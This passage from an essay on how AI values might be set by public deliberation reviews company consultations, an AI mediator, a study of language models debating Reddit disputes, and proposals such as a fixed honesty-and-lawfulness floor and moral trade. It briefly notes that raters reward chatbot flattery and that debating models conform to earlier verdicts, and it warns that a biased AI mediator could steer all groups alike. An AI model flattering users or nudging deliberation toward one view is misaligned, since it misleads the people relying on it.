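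The researchers then ran another survey designed to undermine their own result. Support weakened when, for instance, the decision-makers held moral or political beliefs opposed to the respondent's. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* presents the core findings as robust in standard settings, which is fair. But people who lose a real dispute over an AI system's values will probably suspect that their opponents ran the process, so the conditions in this survey may be more realistic than the standard ones.

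### What AI companies have asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants wrote statements and voted on one another's, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on rules drawn from the results. This project, Collective Constitutional AI, was an early demonstration that a company could use public opinion to train a model. But the participants didn't discuss the statements together, so the project involved little deliberation.

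OpenAI's 2025 exercise was also closer to a survey. The company asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge chatbot answers, compared their judgments with its own written rules for its models, and changed some of the rules, choosing the changes itself. Companies have come closer to real deliberation by working with Stanford University, which ran online polls with Meta and then announced a forum in 2025 on AI agents, with Meta, Cohere and several other companies.

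Companies can use events like these to learn what informed people think about a particular product. The events last hours or days, and no leading company appears to have promised to let one decide its models' values. Companies can therefore choose what to adopt, as governments do when they receive an assembly's report.

### When AI systems run the discussion or join it

AI systems can also help people deliberate. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind tested a mediator called the Habermas Machine. Members of small British groups each wrote an opinion, and the system drafted a statement that it predicted the whole group would support. Members criticised the draft and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups became less divided.

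That is a modest but real advantage, and an AI mediator could serve far more groups than human mediators could. But a statement can be popular because it is vague, as the Italian constitution's phrase about the family was. Bias would also be harder to find with a shared mediator than it was in São Tomé and Príncipe, where different meetings had different leaders. If one slightly biased AI system led every meeting, it might bias all the groups in the same direction.

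Some designs would have AI systems do the deliberating. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave three language models the 1,000 everyday disputes that had most divided users of a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

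In one format, two models judged each dispute at the same time, read each other's reasons and judged it again, for up to four rounds. The revision rate is the share of disputes in which a model changed its first verdict.

| Pair | Revision rates | Agreed at once | Still disagreed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% | 66.1% | 9.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | 53.0% | 11.5% |
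| GPT and Gemini | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% | 53.6% | 17.4% |

GPT looks like the stubborn member of DeGroot's group, since it hardly changed its position and the others moved toward it. But when the models took turns, GPT conformed the most. When Claude spoke first, the two agreed in the first round nearly 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent when GPT spoke first.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that seeing a verdict earlier in the same round multiplied a model's odds of repeating it by 8.7 for GPT and 5.2 for Gemini, but hardly raised them for Claude. If GPT were otherwise equally likely to choose either of two verdicts, it would choose the one already given about 90 per cent of the time.

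When all three models took turns, they agreed on nearly every dispute. But their verdicts depended on the speaking order, so the agreement alone doesn't show that deliberation worked. When GPT spoke first and Claude last, more than 70 per cent of the verdicts cleared the person asking. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. The instructions also affected the verdicts. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to give more weight to consensus, GPT changed its verdicts 5 times as often when debating Claude and 18 times as often when debating Gemini. Agreement rose much less, partly because the two models sometimes swapped positions.

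Each experiment ran only once, so a second run might settle individual disputes differently, and newer models may behave differently. Still, the organiser's choice of speaking order changed the outcome even though the facts stayed the same. Anyone who used AI systems to predict humanity's considered values would need to try many speaking orders, and preferably several unrelated models.

### Proposals that need less agreement

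Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose that every AI system meet a fixed minimum standard, rather than base its values on what people want, with or without extrapolation. The system should be competent at the user's task, but pursue it only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond that minimum, it could adapt to local values on matters where neither side is plainly wrong, such as how much grown children owe their parents. They argue that popular values are often bad. About 30 per cent of adults worldwide think that a child needs physical punishment, and people who rate chatbots tend to reward flattery.

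People can already check much of this against forecasts and real outcomes, which they can't do with humanity's extrapolated wishes. The two approaches would sometimes lead an AI to act differently. Suppose idealized humanity approved of kind lies, such as exaggerating a treatment's chances so that patients keep taking it. An AI that followed extrapolated volition would tell those lies, but one that kept to the floor wouldn't.

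An obvious objection is that the floor is a set of Western values. Kazeev and Phan grant that their defence of it belongs to a tradition, but they answer that facts and outcomes don't depend on what a population prefers. This is convincing for accuracy but much less so for lawfulness, by which they mean predictable rules that apply uniformly, since a slave code can be predictable too. They accept that laws can be unjust and don't want AI systems to carry out every lawful request, but the floor doesn't specify which unjust laws an AI should refuse to help with. It mostly covers questions on which people could converge anyway, and leaves open questions such as how much a fish's pain matters.

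In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, propose AI systems that help people flourish, with users and communities deciding what flourishing means. One user could choose a system that only follows instructions, while another could choose one that holds her to her long-term goals. Many separate bodies would oversee these systems, so capturing one would do less damage.

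Yudkowsky considered giving everyone their own extrapolated wish but rejected it as a starting point. He argued that a collective procedure can hand power to individuals later, but individuals who each control only their own share can't rewrite the rules that divide the shares. Individual wishes are also a problem for babies, because a six-month-old's mind contains no plan to become an adult. An AI that followed that mind alone might turn the baby into something its parents wouldn't recognise. Somebody also has to settle questions that affect everyone, such as whether people may create conscious beings and make them suffer.

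Moral trade, an idea Ord has developed, lets people cooperate without settling such disagreements. Suppose Ana cares most about farm animals and Ben about poor children. Ben agrees to give up meat, which he won't miss much, and in return Ana gives £50 a month to a children's charity. Both think the deal makes the world better, though they still disagree about what matters most.

MacAskill has imagined dividing the universe's galaxies equally among people and letting them trade. If there are ten trillion galaxies and ten billion people, each person could have a thousand. Someone who wants to stay near Earth might swap a thousand distant galaxies for one nearby, and someone who only wants as much bliss as possible would gladly accept. In MichaelA's collection, MacAskill expects this to give "a pretty good outcome", but he isn't sure that anyone could enforce the division. He also worries that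 many owners might miss the correct moral view, if there is one.

Trade doesn't require people to converge on questions of value, which is a great advantage because they rarely have. But it needs rules against threats, since an owner could demand payment for not building something horrible. Like the bargain at Philadelphia, it also protects only those who have something to offer. It would not protect animals, or conscious beings that an owner created on his own property, because they would own no galaxies to trade.
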